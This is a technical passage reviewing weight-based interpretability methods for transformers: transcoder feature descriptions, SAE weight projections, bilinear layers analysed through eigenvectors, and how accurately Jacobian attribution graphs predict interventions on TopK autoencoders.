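3. Run the model on each candidate input token by itself, and keep the tokens that activate the feature.

The method goes through the layers in order, because the second step reuses the descriptions of earlier features. At the end it merges different forms of the same word.

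The third step requires running the model, but only on single tokens. This step is hard to omit because the cut-off in the second step is lenient. If the virtual weights from each earlier layer of 16,384 features were normally distributed, about 22 per layer would exceed 3 standard deviations by chance. For example, one layer 21 feature in Gemma-2-2B responds to insects that live on plants, but one of its strongest virtual weights comes from a feature for questions and FAQ pages. The single-token check filters out such connections. There is no similar check for output tokens, so the researchers made them an optional part of the description.

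### Two features for "all"

Gemma-2-2B has a feature in layer 18 and another in layer 20 that both respond to forms of the word "all". The first step is enough to describe the layer 18 feature, whose top tokens include "All", "all" and "ALL". For the layer 20 feature, the same step gives "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", the last parts of names such as Phnom Penh. None of these activates the feature. The second step supplies the right candidates because the layer 20 feature has an extremely strong virtual weight from the layer 18 feature.

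To see whether the model uses these connections, the researchers ran it on the prompt "The team completed all" and compared the attribution graph with a graph drawn from the weights. Both graphs contain the strong connection between the two features, a connection from a layer 16 feature to the layer 20 feature, and one from a layer 0 feature to the layer 18 feature. The attribution graph also contains edges that the weight-based graph can't include because they depend on the earlier words of the prompt.

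On this prompt, the embedding of "all" contributes 60.67 to the layer 18 feature, and the next largest contribution is 8.39, so this feature clearly gets its activation directly from the token. The source of the layer 20 feature's activation is less clear. The layer 18 feature contributes 8.03 to it, but the embedding of "all" contributes 8.91, even though "all" is not among the layer 20 feature's top tokens.

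Both results can be right. The de-embedding ranks tokens against each other, so "all" could have a fairly high score and still come below "Penh". An edge in the attribution graph can also include effects that pass through attention heads, which the de-embedding leaves out. Either way, a list of top tokens can miss the token that matters most. The comparison covers only one prompt, and the researchers say they can't guarantee that the same connections matter in every text that contains "all".

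### Scores against activation-based descriptions

The researchers applied WeightLens to GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They report detailed scores for Gemma, with about 250 features per layer. The scores come from FADE, a framework that uses a language model as a judge, so a language model comes back in at this stage. FADE has four measures:

- *Clarity* is high if new text written to fit the description activates the feature.
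- *Responsiveness* is high if the feature is more active on existing text that fits the description than on other text.
- *Purity* is high if the feature is active only on text that fits.
- *Faithfulness* is high if changing the feature's activation changes how often the described concept appears in the model's output.

The two activation-based baselines were the descriptions on the website Neuronpedia and MaxAct*, a method that summarizes 15 of a feature's 1,000 strongest examples. The table gives averages over the ten layers with published scores.

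| Measure | WeightLens | Neuronpedia | MaxAct* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Responsiveness | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Purity | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Faithfulness | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

WeightLens had the highest clarity and the lowest purity in all ten layers. The clarity result is less impressive than it looks, because WeightLens keeps only tokens that activate the feature on their own, and text written from a list of tokens will usually contain those tokens. The comparison also uses features that respond to particular tokens, which are the ones WeightLens can describe. Low purity means the features are also active on other things, so the lists are often correct but incomplete.

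Adding the output tokens lowered clarity in every layer. Faithfulness was close to zero for every method. The researchers think this is because the model is redundant enough that changing one transcoder feature rarely has a large effect.

### Which features the weights describe

WeightLens produced descriptions for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Many of the described features are in early layers and respond to a word or its variants wherever they occur. Others are in late layers and connect a token to a likely continuation, such as "apologize" to "for".

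Features that depend on context mostly could not be described from their weights. These features are concentrated in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama. Results were worst in layer 12 of Gemma, even though only about six of its features are active on a typical token and sparse features are supposed to be easy to interpret.

Such a feature gets part of its input from other tokens through attention, and the virtual weights in the second step leave that part out. The third step removes the context the feature depends on, so even a correct candidate can fail the check.

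A layer 3 feature in Gemma is active on code for drawing plots. As expected, it has a strong virtual weight from a layer 2 feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted". But WeightLens drops these words because neither activates the layer 3 feature on its own. It keeps "receptor", which activates the feature and occurs in many of its strongest examples. The resulting description is accurate but leaves out the plotting code. A looser check would keep this connection, along with many meaningless ones.

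Activation-based descriptions also scored poorly on the features that WeightLens couldn't describe, so part of the difficulty may come from the features themselves, which can respond to very specific patterns.

### Adding context with CircuitLens

The same paper's second method, CircuitLens, runs the model on text. Whenever a feature is active, it calculates how much each earlier token contributed through each attention head, and hides all but the strongest contributors from the explainer. One layer 12 feature is active on a wide range of nouns with no obvious theme. Hiding the other words shows that each noun refers to something the text has explicitly mentioned or marked with a word such as "this", "former" or "latter".

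CircuitLens also identifies which of the next 15 tokens a feature helped to produce. Another feature, in layer 21, is active on the word "on" and certain verbs, but we learn little from this. It mainly makes the model write phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on".

Some features respond to several unrelated things, so CircuitLens groups the passages by the features and heads that contributed to the activation. The explainer describes each group separately and then combines the descriptions. Features in layer 0 had 1.05 groups on average, and those in layer 7 had 4.5. The grouping can be too fine. A feature for colours, mostly of clothing, was split into white clothes and green or black containers, with a grey mouse left over.

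When CircuitLens used the same 2.3 billion tokens as MaxAct*, its average clarity was 0.62, compared with 0.43 for MaxAct* on the same features. With only 24 million tokens, about 1% as many, CircuitLens also had a clarity of 0.43. Adding the tokens from WeightLens raised this to 0.51, so weights can partly make up for a lack of text. The smaller sample lowered purity more, to 0.45, compared with 0.62 for MaxAct*. In layer 12, clarity was at most 0.27, even with the large sample.

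CircuitLens is also expensive. The input analysis takes about 8 GPU-hours per 1,000 features, so covering all of Gemma-2-2B would take about 3,400.

### SAE features and what they do

WeightLens needs transcoders. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe SAE features from weights by comparing each feature with parts of the model instead of with other features. They studied Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using four projections:

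| Vector | Compared with | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Token embeddings | Input tokens that activate the feature |
| Decoder | Output vectors | Next tokens that the feature makes more likely |
| Decoder | Query matrices of the next layer | What a token with this feature attends to |
| Decoder | Key matrices of the next layer | How much later tokens attend to a token with this feature |

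Liu and Deng call a feature *semantic* if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and in their embeddings, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. They set the cut-offs for these criteria at the median values of one layer, and by the second projection 25.6% of the features in Gemma-2-9B are then semantic. The share rises to 50.5% with cut-offs at the 25th percentile and falls to 10.0% with cut-offs at the 75th.

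The pattern across layers is more robust. In both Gemma models, semantic features are common in early and late layers and rarer in the middle, much as WeightLens found. In Llama, the semantic features identified with the encoder projection are almost all in the first third of the model. With the decoder projection, there are almost none in the first layers and more than 50% in the last. Llama has separate matrices for token embeddings and output vectors, while Gemma uses one matrix for both. With the decoder projection alone, Llama's early features would appear to have no clear meaning.

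Liu and Deng tested the three decoder projections by ablation. They removed semantic features one at a time and measured the change in the logit of the token that the weights associate most strongly with each feature. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 across layers, compared with at most 0.13 for control features.

This result is convincing evidence for the direction of the effect, but probably not for its size. Each semantic feature was tested on the passage that activates it most, while its control only had to be active at the same point and have a decoder vector of similar length. Ablation removes the decoder vector multiplied by the activation, so ablating a semantic feature probably removed a much larger vector than ablating its control.

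Ablation can't test the encoder projection, because removing what a feature writes doesn't show what activates it. Liu and Deng instead rely on a language model's judgment of whether the top tokens share a meaning. A list of tokens can pass this test even if none of them activates the feature. The single-token check in WeightLens would be a more direct test.

The two attention projections give some information about features without clear tokens. Liu and Deng simulated attention between all pairs of features in a dictionary. They call a feature a *query specialist* if some head in the next layer gives more than 95% of the feature's attention to ten other features. About 54% of the features in Gemma-2-9B are query specialists, compared with 10% in Llama. Removing a query specialist changed that head's attention far more than removing a control did. However, the controls have the same weakness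 as before.

In the Gemma models, non-semantic features tend to have stronger connections to attention. We can therefore sometimes learn from the weights that a feature influences a particular attention head, even when its tokens make no sense, but this doesn't tell us what the feature represents. The simulation also compares each feature with every other feature in the dictionary, although only a small share of them are active on any real text.

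### A map of possible connections

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, covers a whole model in this way, but with attention heads and neurons instead of learned features. This avoids the errors of a dictionary. Wang measures how well the output of one component, with write matrix W, lines up with what a later component reads through a matrix R:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is 0 if nothing the first component writes can reach the second directly. For two neurons, C is the absolute value of the cosine between the vector one writes and the vector the other reads. If the directions are random, C² averages exactly 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions in the residual stream. Calculating C for all 630 million pairs in GPT-2 small takes 15 seconds on one consumer GPU.

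Nearly half of the connections between heads in GPT-2 small are well above chance, so being above chance is a poor filter. Wang instead compares each connection with others of the same type that span the same number of layers, and keeps only the outliers. This approach is close to the first assumption of WeightLens. The 1,051 connections that remain, out of 28,512 possible, divide the heads into five groups.

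One group of 30 heads on the map includes all five of the model's known *induction heads*, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Wang gave the model random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and measured how much better it predicted the repeat. Fixing the outputs of all 30 heads at their average values removed 94.7% of this improvement, while doing the same to random sets of heads typically removed 1.9%. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%, so other heads in the group also contribute to copying.

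This is good evidence that strong connections in the weights can identify components that work together. But Wang picked this group because earlier methods had identified its induction heads from their behaviour. The map doesn't show what the other four groups do.

Wang stresses that the map contains the channels that the weights permit, and that only running the model shows which of them carry information on a given input. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) likewise distinguishes what a transcoder feature can read and write from the connections used on a particular input.

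Wang leaves a map of features to future work. For two features, C would be the absolute value of their virtual weight divided by the lengths of the two vectors. This would put connections on a common scale with a known chance level but lose the sign, so a feature that activates another would look the same as one that suppresses it.

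## Bilinear layers, where feature interactions are fixed by the weights

Weight-based methods for ordinary transformers have to work around the nonlinear function in each MLP layer, for instance by training a transcoder to replace the layer. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) proposed changing the model instead, so that its MLP layers can be analysed exactly.

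Many recent language models use a *gated linear unit* in place of the plain MLP described earlier. It multiplies the input by two matrices, W and V, and applies a nonlinear function σ to one of the results. It then multiplies the two results entry by entry (written ⊙) and uses a third matrix, P, to get back to the size of the residual stream. A *bilinear layer* is the same thing without σ:

gated layer: P((Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx))

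bilinear layer: P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

The bilinear layer is still nonlinear, since doubling x quadruples the output, but multiplication is its only nonlinearity. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces circuits through ordinary gated layers by holding part of the gate at the value it takes on each input, so the connections apply only to that input. This step doesn't apply to a bilinear layer, which has no gate to hold fixed.

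### One matrix for each output direction

A hidden unit with the weight vectors w and v computes (w · x)(v · x), which we can also write as xᵀ(wvᵀ)x. The matrix wvᵀ has one entry for every pair of input coordinates. The score of a later feature t is a weighted sum of the hidden units, so we can add up their matrices with the same weights and get a single matrix Q:

score of t = xᵀQx

The entries of Q at (i, j) and (j, i) both multiply xᵢxⱼ, so only their sum affects the output. We can therefore replace each with their average, which makes Q symmetric. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* that two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetric matrices agree, even if their W, V and P differ.

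The gradient of xᵀQx is 2Qx. It changes with the input, but Q doesn't. If the input is a sum of features, each with an activation z and a decoder vector d, the Jacobian connection from feature s to t is

strength(s → t) = 2 × sum over all features r of (d_s · Q d_r) × z_r

The numbers in brackets come from the weights alone. They determine in advance how s affects t for every possible combination of active features.

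In a trivial sense, the weights fix feature interactions in any network, because the weights of a ReLU layer also determine its derivatives. But those derivatives depend on which neurons are active, and a layer with 2,048 neurons has far too many combinations of active neurons to list. For a bilinear layer, a single table of feature pairs describes the interactions for every input.

### An example with two features

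Suppose features A and B have the decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the activations a and b. The layer has one hidden unit, which computes (a + 2b)(2a + b), and feature T reads the result. The score of T is then 2a² + 5ab + 2b², so

Q = [2, 2.5; 2.5, 2]

with the two rows separated by a semicolon. The 2s are the interactions of A and B with themselves. The coefficient of ab is 5, split between two entries. The derivatives of T are 4a + 5b with respect to A and 5a + 4b with respect to B.

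| Activations (a, b) | Score of T | Derivative for A | Derivative for B | First eigenvector | Second eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 35 | 17 | 19 | 36 | −1 |
| (0, 2) | 8 | 10 | 8 | 9 | −1 |

On the second input, A is inactive, but the derivative with respect to A is still 10 because of B. On the first input, the derivative is 17, so we would estimate that removing A lowers the score by 3 × 17 = 51. It actually lowers the score by 33, from 35 to 2. The difference of 18 is A's interaction with itself, 2 × 3², which we can also get from Q. So for this layer we can calculate the exact effect of removing a feature without running the layer again.

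### Eigenvectors

*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms et al., 2024) develops this into a method for trained models. The method uses one SAE before the layer and one after it. For each output feature, it calculates d_s · Q d_r for every pair of input features. Each connection is a number for three features, two input features that interact and the output feature that receives the result.

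With the dictionaries of 2,048 features used for the smallest language model, each output feature has about 2.1 million pairs of input features. All the output features together have 4.3 billion pairs, about a thousand times the number of virtual weights between two dictionaries of that size.

Pearce and colleagues therefore also summarize Q by its eigenvectors. Any symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … such that

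xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

Written this way, the score has no cross-terms, so we can interpret each direction separately. In the example, the first eigenvector is (1, 1)/√2, with an eigenvalue of 4.5, and the second is (1, −1)/√2, with an eigenvalue of −0.5. The last two columns of the table show what each contributes. Keeping only the first eigenvector gives a score of 36 instead of 35.

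The error from dropping eigenvectors is also bounded. If no dropped eigenvalue is larger than 0.5 in magnitude, the score changes by at most 0.5 times the squared length of x, on any input. Pearce and colleagues suggest that bounds of this kind could one day support safety guarantees.

Because of the squares, an input along an eigenvector v has the same effect as its exact opposite, an input along −v. Adding biases to Wx and Vx relaxes this symmetry by giving the layer linear and constant terms, which we can treat as interactions with an extra feature that always equals 1. Most of the models in the study had no biases, and Pearce and colleagues found that this did not harm performance.

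### Image classifiers

The first tests used networks with a single bilinear layer, trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on a similar collection of clothing pictures. In these networks, the output directions are the classes. For the digit 5, the two eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues detect the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two detect the bottom curve. The eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues mostly detect signs of another digit, such as an upward curve at the top right.

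Each digit had up to 512 eigenvectors, but only a small fraction had non-negligible eigenvalues. Keeping only a handful per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues were also similar between training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

Pearce and colleagues also saw overfitting in the weights. Without regularization, some eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels near the edge of the image. Adding noise to the training images made the eigenvectors look more like digits. The researchers used the eigenvectors to build patterns that, when added to an image, make the network misclassify it as a chosen digit. Building these patterns required no training and no runs of the network. The patterns lowered accuracy much more than scrambled versions did.

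Pearce and colleagues also tried a task with a known answer, taken from an interpretability challenge. The network has to answer "true" if an image resembles a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. Earlier researchers had solved the challenge using several methods, knowledge of the training data and a hint. In the bilinear network, a single large eigenvector showed the target picture. But Pearce and colleagues had to train this network themselves, because their method doesn't work on the challenge's original network. A squared dot product also suits the task unusually well, since it treats a pattern and its negative alike.

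### Small language models

For text, Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with 33 million parameters on simple children's stories. They describe in detail one circuit, which they say they cherry-picked. Two output features in layer 4 are active on words such as "not" and "never". One makes positive words such as "good" more likely, and the other does the same for negative words such as "bad". The two features' decoder vectors point in almost opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.975).

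The interactions behind the first of these features resemble an AND gate. Input features for negation have strong positive interactions with input features that promote negative words. Neither kind interacts much with itself, so neither can activate the output feature alone. When both are present, the layer changes the model's expectation from "bad" to "good".

The eigenvalues show the same thing. Two stand out, at 0.62 and −0.66. An exact AND gate computes a product, and

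ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)²

so it needs one positive and one negative eigenvalue of equal size. If only one of the two features is active, the squares are equal and cancel. The two eigenvectors alone predicted the output feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 at large values.

This result is hard to get from first-order connections. At an input where the negation feature is inactive, the derivative of the output feature with respect to the negative-word feature is close to zero, and you can't tell from that value that a "not" would change it. The interaction table shows this dependence on negation explicitly.

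To see whether the circuit was typical, the researchers measured how well a few eigenvectors predict the activations of many SAE features. They also included two models trained on web text, with 162 million and 335 million parameters. Predictions from a single eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with the actual activations, and with two eigenvectors the correlation was above 0.75 for most features.

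These results are good for so few components but weaker than the image results. A correlation of 0.75 accounts for only 56% of the variance. The correlations also cover only tokens on which the feature was active, because they were generally lower on other tokens. The eigenvectors are therefore better at predicting how active a feature is than whether it is active at all.

The figures also depend on how long the SAE was trained. For one layer of the largest model, the researchers trained five SAEs for different lengths of time, keeping the layer's weights fixed. Sixteen times as much training raised the average correlation with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, but lowered the reconstruction error only from 0.17 to 0.15. So a feature may seem to need many eigenvectors just because its SAE was undertrained.

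### Several layers at once

Interactions quickly become more complicated as bilinear layers are stacked. The first layer multiplies pairs of inputs, the second multiplies pairs of those products, and L layers can produce products of up to 2^L inputs. With 2,048 features, two layers allow more than 700 billion combinations of four features for each output.

*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that avoids listing these combinations. It works through the layers one at a time and finds the directions between them that matter to the whole network. In a three-layer network that reads house numbers in photographs, removing about 70% of the dimensions did not reduce accuracy, and removing about 90% reduced it slightly.

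Analyzing one layer at a time can make a simple network look complicated. Ordinary singular value decomposition suggested that the network used between 83 and 229 dimensions at each of the four points between its matrices, while the new algorithm, which looks at the whole network, found between 2 and 13. In the first two layers, about 90% of the interactions, by size, were with the constant input, so these layers were nearly linear.

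Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the same mathematics to compare two networks on all inputs at once. They trained a digit classifier, then taught it a backdoor that made it classify any image with a small black diamond as a 9. Its accuracy on normal images did not reveal the backdoor. They then measured how sharply different comparisons separated versions of the network from before and after the backdoor training. The score was 0.09 for comparing outputs on normal images, 0.24 for comparing weights with their method, and 0.43 for applying their method to the output "9" alone.

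One advantage of having the interactions in the weights is that nobody needed to know the trigger. But the comparison requires a version of the network without the backdoor. The experiments are also better evidence that the method detects a change than that it can find the components responsible.

### The cost of removing the gate

Bilinear layers perform almost as well as the usual gated layers in the language models tested so far. On children's stories, Pearce and colleagues measured a loss of 1.337 for a bilinear model and 1.321 for a model with SwiGLU, a common gated layer, after the same number of passes through the data. The SwiGLU model reached the bilinear model's loss with 6% less training. With equal training time, the difference almost disappeared because bilinear layers run faster.

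In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) found that the two performed about equally in models with 500 million parameters. These models are very small by current standards, so the effect on a leading model's performance is unknown. The gap is clearer in deep image networks. In experiments by Dooms and colleagues, bilinear networks with one to four layers were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks.

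The larger practical problem is that deployed models already use other activation functions. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that a bilinear layer requires training from scratch. Pearce and colleagues tried to avoid this by converting TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters. They gradually made its gates linear over 120 million tokens, then trained it on another 280 million. Its loss ended up about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same text with its gates unchanged. This is promising, but the converted model's circuits may differ from the original's.

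Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, instead designed a gate that keeps the eigenvectors similar to those of bilinear networks. In image classifiers, the most important eigenvectors had cosine similarities of at least 0.95 with their bilinear counterparts. On children's stories, the new gate gave a loss of 1.902, slightly lower than the bilinear layer's 1.907. But with any gate, the eigenvectors no longer reproduce the layer's output exactly.

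One can also approximate a model's layers without changing the model. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives the quadratic function that best matches an MLP or gated layer, assuming that the inputs follow a normal distribution or a mixture of normal distributions. For a small MNIST network, quadratics explained more than 95% of the variance in the outputs. The paper doesn't show that this works for the layers of a language model, whose inputs may be far from normally distributed. If the best quadratic is a poor match, adding cubic terms is not feasible at realistic sizes.

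### Beyond a single layer and token

Q describes what happens inside one MLP layer on one token. Normalization affects interactions more than it affects ordinary virtual weights, because doubling the spread of the vector being normalized halves a virtual weight but cuts an interaction to a quarter.

Attention is harder to handle because ordinary attention patterns aren't polynomials in the input, so no fixed table can describe them. *TensorLens* (2026) writes an entire ordinary transformer as one large array of numbers, but that array changes with the input. Riggs, like Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, uses *bilinear attention*, which multiplies two simpler attention patterns together. In Riggs's experiments, models with both kinds of bilinear layer needed about 4% more training data than standard ones to reach the same loss. Riggs estimates that the true difference is between 15% worse and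 10% better. A small part of the attention calculation in these models was still not polynomial.

A complete table of interactions also doesn't show which of them occur on real text. The SAEs for the children's-story model keep 30 features active on each token, so at most 465 of the 2.1 million pairs can affect a given output feature on any token, or about one in 4,500. Researchers still have to run the model to find out which pairs are active together and to separate useful interactions from interference. Obtaining the features also required running the model, since Pearce and colleagues trained their SAEs on its activations and interpreted the features from the text that activates them.

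## How well Jacobian connections predict an intervention

In a bilinear layer, the effect of removing a feature can be calculated exactly from a fixed table of interactions. Ordinary transformers have no such table, so researchers estimate the effect from derivatives. There is little evidence on how accurate these estimates are. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, found no standalone audit of attribution graphs or CLTs comparable to the audits of autoencoders.

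In November 2026, Li tested graphs of Jacobian connections between SAEs on neighbouring layers in detail. The derivatives predicted the later features' encoder scores fairly well, but converting those scores into activations in the usual way made the predictions inaccurate for TopK SAEs.

### From scores to activations

When we remove an earlier feature, the graph predicts that each later feature's encoder score will change by the negative of the attribution between the two features. One derivative calculation gives the predicted changes for all later features, including inactive ones.

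The usual procedure then adds these changes to the activations of the later features that were active before the removal and leaves the others at zero. Li calls this the *standard graph*. It relies on the same features staying active.

With TopK, that often fails, because the kth largest score acts as a cutoff. If a removal raises a feature's score from just below the cutoff to just above it, the feature's activation jumps from zero to roughly the cutoff. Another feature then drops out of the k selected, and its activation falls from roughly the cutoff to zero. The derivative misses both jumps, just as it missed the neuron that B kept switched off in the two-dimensional example at the start.

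Li defines a feature's *margin* as the distance its score must move, with all other scores held fixed, before the feature enters or leaves. If θ_k is the kth largest score and θ_(k+1) the next one down,

margin = score − max(θ_(k+1), 0), if the feature is active

margin = score − max(θ_k, 0), if it is inactive

A feature's margin is positive when the feature is active and negative when it is inactive. The zeros are there because TopK, as used here, never selects a feature with a negative score.

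Li's alternative, the *margin graph*, uses the same derivatives but adds the predicted changes to all the scores and then applies the TopK rule again:

standard graph: new activation = old activation + predicted change, for features active before; 0 for the rest

margin graph: new activations = TopK(old scores + predicted changes)

### An example with five features

Suppose the later SAE has five features and k = 2. We remove an earlier feature whose activation is 2, so each predicted change is −2 times the connection strength.

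| Feature | Old score | Margin | Strength | Predicted change | New score | Standard graph | Margin graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 2.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0 |
| C | 2.7 | −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.2 | 2.9 | 0 | 2.9 |
| D | 1.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | +1.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | −0.5 | −3.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns show the predicted activations. Before the removal, A and B are active. After it, C's predicted score is higher than B's, so if the predicted scores are right, the last column shows the true activations.

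C's score would need to rise by 0.3 for C to become active if the other scores stayed the same. It rises by only 0.2, but C becomes active because B's score falls at the same time. D's score rises by far more, but it starts too far below the cutoff for D to become active. Comparing the new scores with the old cutoff of 3.0 would give the wrong answer, because both B and C would be inactive.

Li measures a prediction's relative error, which is the length of its error vector divided by the length of the true change in activations. A perfect prediction has a relative error of 0, and predicting no change gives 1. In the example, the activations of A, B and C change by −0.2, −3.0 and +2.9, a vector of length 4.18. The standard graph is wrong by 2.6 on B and 2.9 on C, an error vector of length 3.89. Its relative error is therefore 0.93, hardly better than predicting no change, even though every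 score it used was correct.

### When selecting again is exact

Li proves that the margin graph gives the exact value of every later activation if the layers in between respond linearly along the whole intervention and no two scores are tied. A linear response means, for example, that removing half of the feature changes the later residual stream exactly half as much as removing all of it, and in the same direction. Under these conditions, the predicted scores equal the true scores, so applying the SAE's own rule to them gives the true activations.

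The theorem separates two sources of error. Any error in the margin graph comes from *curvature*, meaning that the derivatives change during the removal as attention patterns, normalization and neurons respond to it. The standard graph also has an error that remains even without curvature.

A second theorem covers layers that are only roughly linear. It bounds the error in each predicted score. The prediction that a feature is active or inactive must be right if the feature's new margin exceeds its error bound plus the largest error bound among the features on the other side of the cutoff. In the example, C's new margin is 2.9 − 2.6 = 0.3, so the prediction that C enters must be right if every score is accurate to within 0.14, because the two bounds then add up to only 0.28.

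Li couldn't verify the bound along a whole intervention, so estimated it from three points. With an added limit on the size of the intervention, this check accepted 59% to 87% of the predicted states for single features, and all the accepted predictions were correct. But many of these states were easy to predict because most features are inactive and far below the cutoff.

### Li's measurements

Li used five public pairs of TopK SAEs, each with SAEs on two consecutive layers. Four pairs are for versions of Pythia-70M and one is for Pythia-160M. The Pythia-70M SAEs keep k = 16 features active, and the Pythia-160M SAEs keep 32. A sixth public pair uses ReLU. Li also trained eight pairs on Pythia-70M, with 16,384 features and k = 32. Six of these pairs started from different random seeds. The other two shared a starting point but were trained on the data in different orders.

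At 512 places in held-out text, Li removed each active earlier feature one at a time, reran the next block, and compared the true activations on the same token with both predictions. In the table, "Changed selections" is the share of removals that changed which later features were active. "Share of change" is the share of the squared change in activations that occurred in features that became active or inactive, averaged over those removals.

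| SAE pair | Changed selections | Share of change | Median error, standard graph | Median error, margin graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3–4 (main pair) | 84% | 0.77 | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 1–2 | 74% | 0.84 | 0.803 | 0.073 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 4–5 | 89% | 0.75 | 0.784 | 0.106 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6–7 | 89% | 0.73 | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3–4 | 88% | 0.80 | 0.794 | 0.128 |
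| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3–4, ReLU | 69% | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.022 |
| Eight trained pairs (average) | 92% | 0.79 | 0.842 | 0.050 |

Removing a single feature nearly always changes which TopK features are active in the next layer, and the features that enter or leave the active set account for most of the change in that layer. The score needed to be active is low, at 6% to 15% of the largest score, and the highest-scoring inactive feature is usually very close to it. For a typical feature that enters or leaves, the activation changes 5.7 to 10.1 times as much as the score.

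The ReLU pair shows how much of the error comes from TopK. On the same model and layers, the standard graph's error is 0.794 with TopK and 0.075 with ReLU. Features often cross zero with ReLU too, but a ReLU activation grows continuously from zero, so crossing makes little difference. The two sets of SAEs were also trained differently, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but the mathematics predicts a difference of this kind. JumpReLU, which the CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues use, also makes activations jump at a threshold. Li defines the margin for JumpReLU too but didn't test it.

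Reducing a feature's activation by 10% changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases on the public TopK pairs. On the main pair, the standard graph's median error was then 0.017, close to the margin graph's 0.010. This median mostly reflects the interventions that left the same features active, so it understates the derivative's error when the selection changes. Smaller interventions cause jumps less often, but the jumps that do occur aren't much smaller. When Li halved the activation, the standard graph's error was 0.702, against 0.042 for the margin graph.

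Two other studies of SAE features also found that derivatives work best for modest changes. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares attributions with the effects of changing features. The two matched in nearly all cases for small changes, and the match was still strong for changes scaled to a feature's maximum observed activation. With a much larger change, the attribution was off by more than half its size for most of the pairs tested. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports 36,000 interventions on graphs of conversations. The signs of the predicted and observed effects almost always matched, but the correlation between their sizes fell as conversations got longer. That test used only the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, and the signs of those edges are probably the easiest to get right.

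### How crowded the cutoff is

The number of features near the cutoff depends on a choice researchers make when training the SAE. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and checked which features stayed active when a text was paraphrased. Of the active features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% became inactive, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

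They then varied k and the number of features separately. As k rose from 32 to 128, the share of examples with almost no gap between the last feature selected and the first one rejected rose from 10% to 54%. Changing the number of features made little difference. A larger k also made the SAE's reconstructions more accurate, but increasing k to capture more of the model will probably make the graph's active features less stable. Rewording a sentence is a much bigger change than removing one feature, but both can push a feature across the cutoff.

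### What selecting again can and can't fix

The margin graph was good at identifying which features enter. On the public TopK pairs, 80% to 90% of the features it predicted would enter did so, and it found 82% to 92% of those that entered. It combines a feature's closeness to the cutoff with the size of its predicted increase, and neither is enough alone. On the main pair, Li ranked the inactive features by the margin graph, by closeness alone and by predicted increase alone, and took as many from the top of each ranking as had actually entered. Of the features taken, 85% had entered with the margin graph's ranking and 43% with closeness. With predicted increase, the share was less than 3%, because most features with a large increase are like D in the example.

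The margin graph's accuracy also depends on using the new cutoff. Li tested a version that used all the predicted scores but compared them with the old cutoff. Across removals and the two milder interventions combined, this version's median error on the main pair was 0.516, compared with 0.033 for the margin graph.

Better derivatives don't help much without selecting again. Recalculating the attention weights after the intervention lowered the standard graph's error on the main pair only from 0.564 to 0.552. When combined with selecting again, the same correction lowered the margin graph's error from 0.033 to 0.024. *Integrated gradients*, which average the derivative over several points along the intervention, lowered that error to about 0.00003 with five points.

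The margin graph's remaining error is therefore almost certainly due to curvature. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) handles curvature differently, by splitting the error of a first-order estimate into a dominant, calculable quadratic term and a smaller remainder. This requires the measured quantity to be smooth, but a TopK activation isn't smooth where the selection changes.

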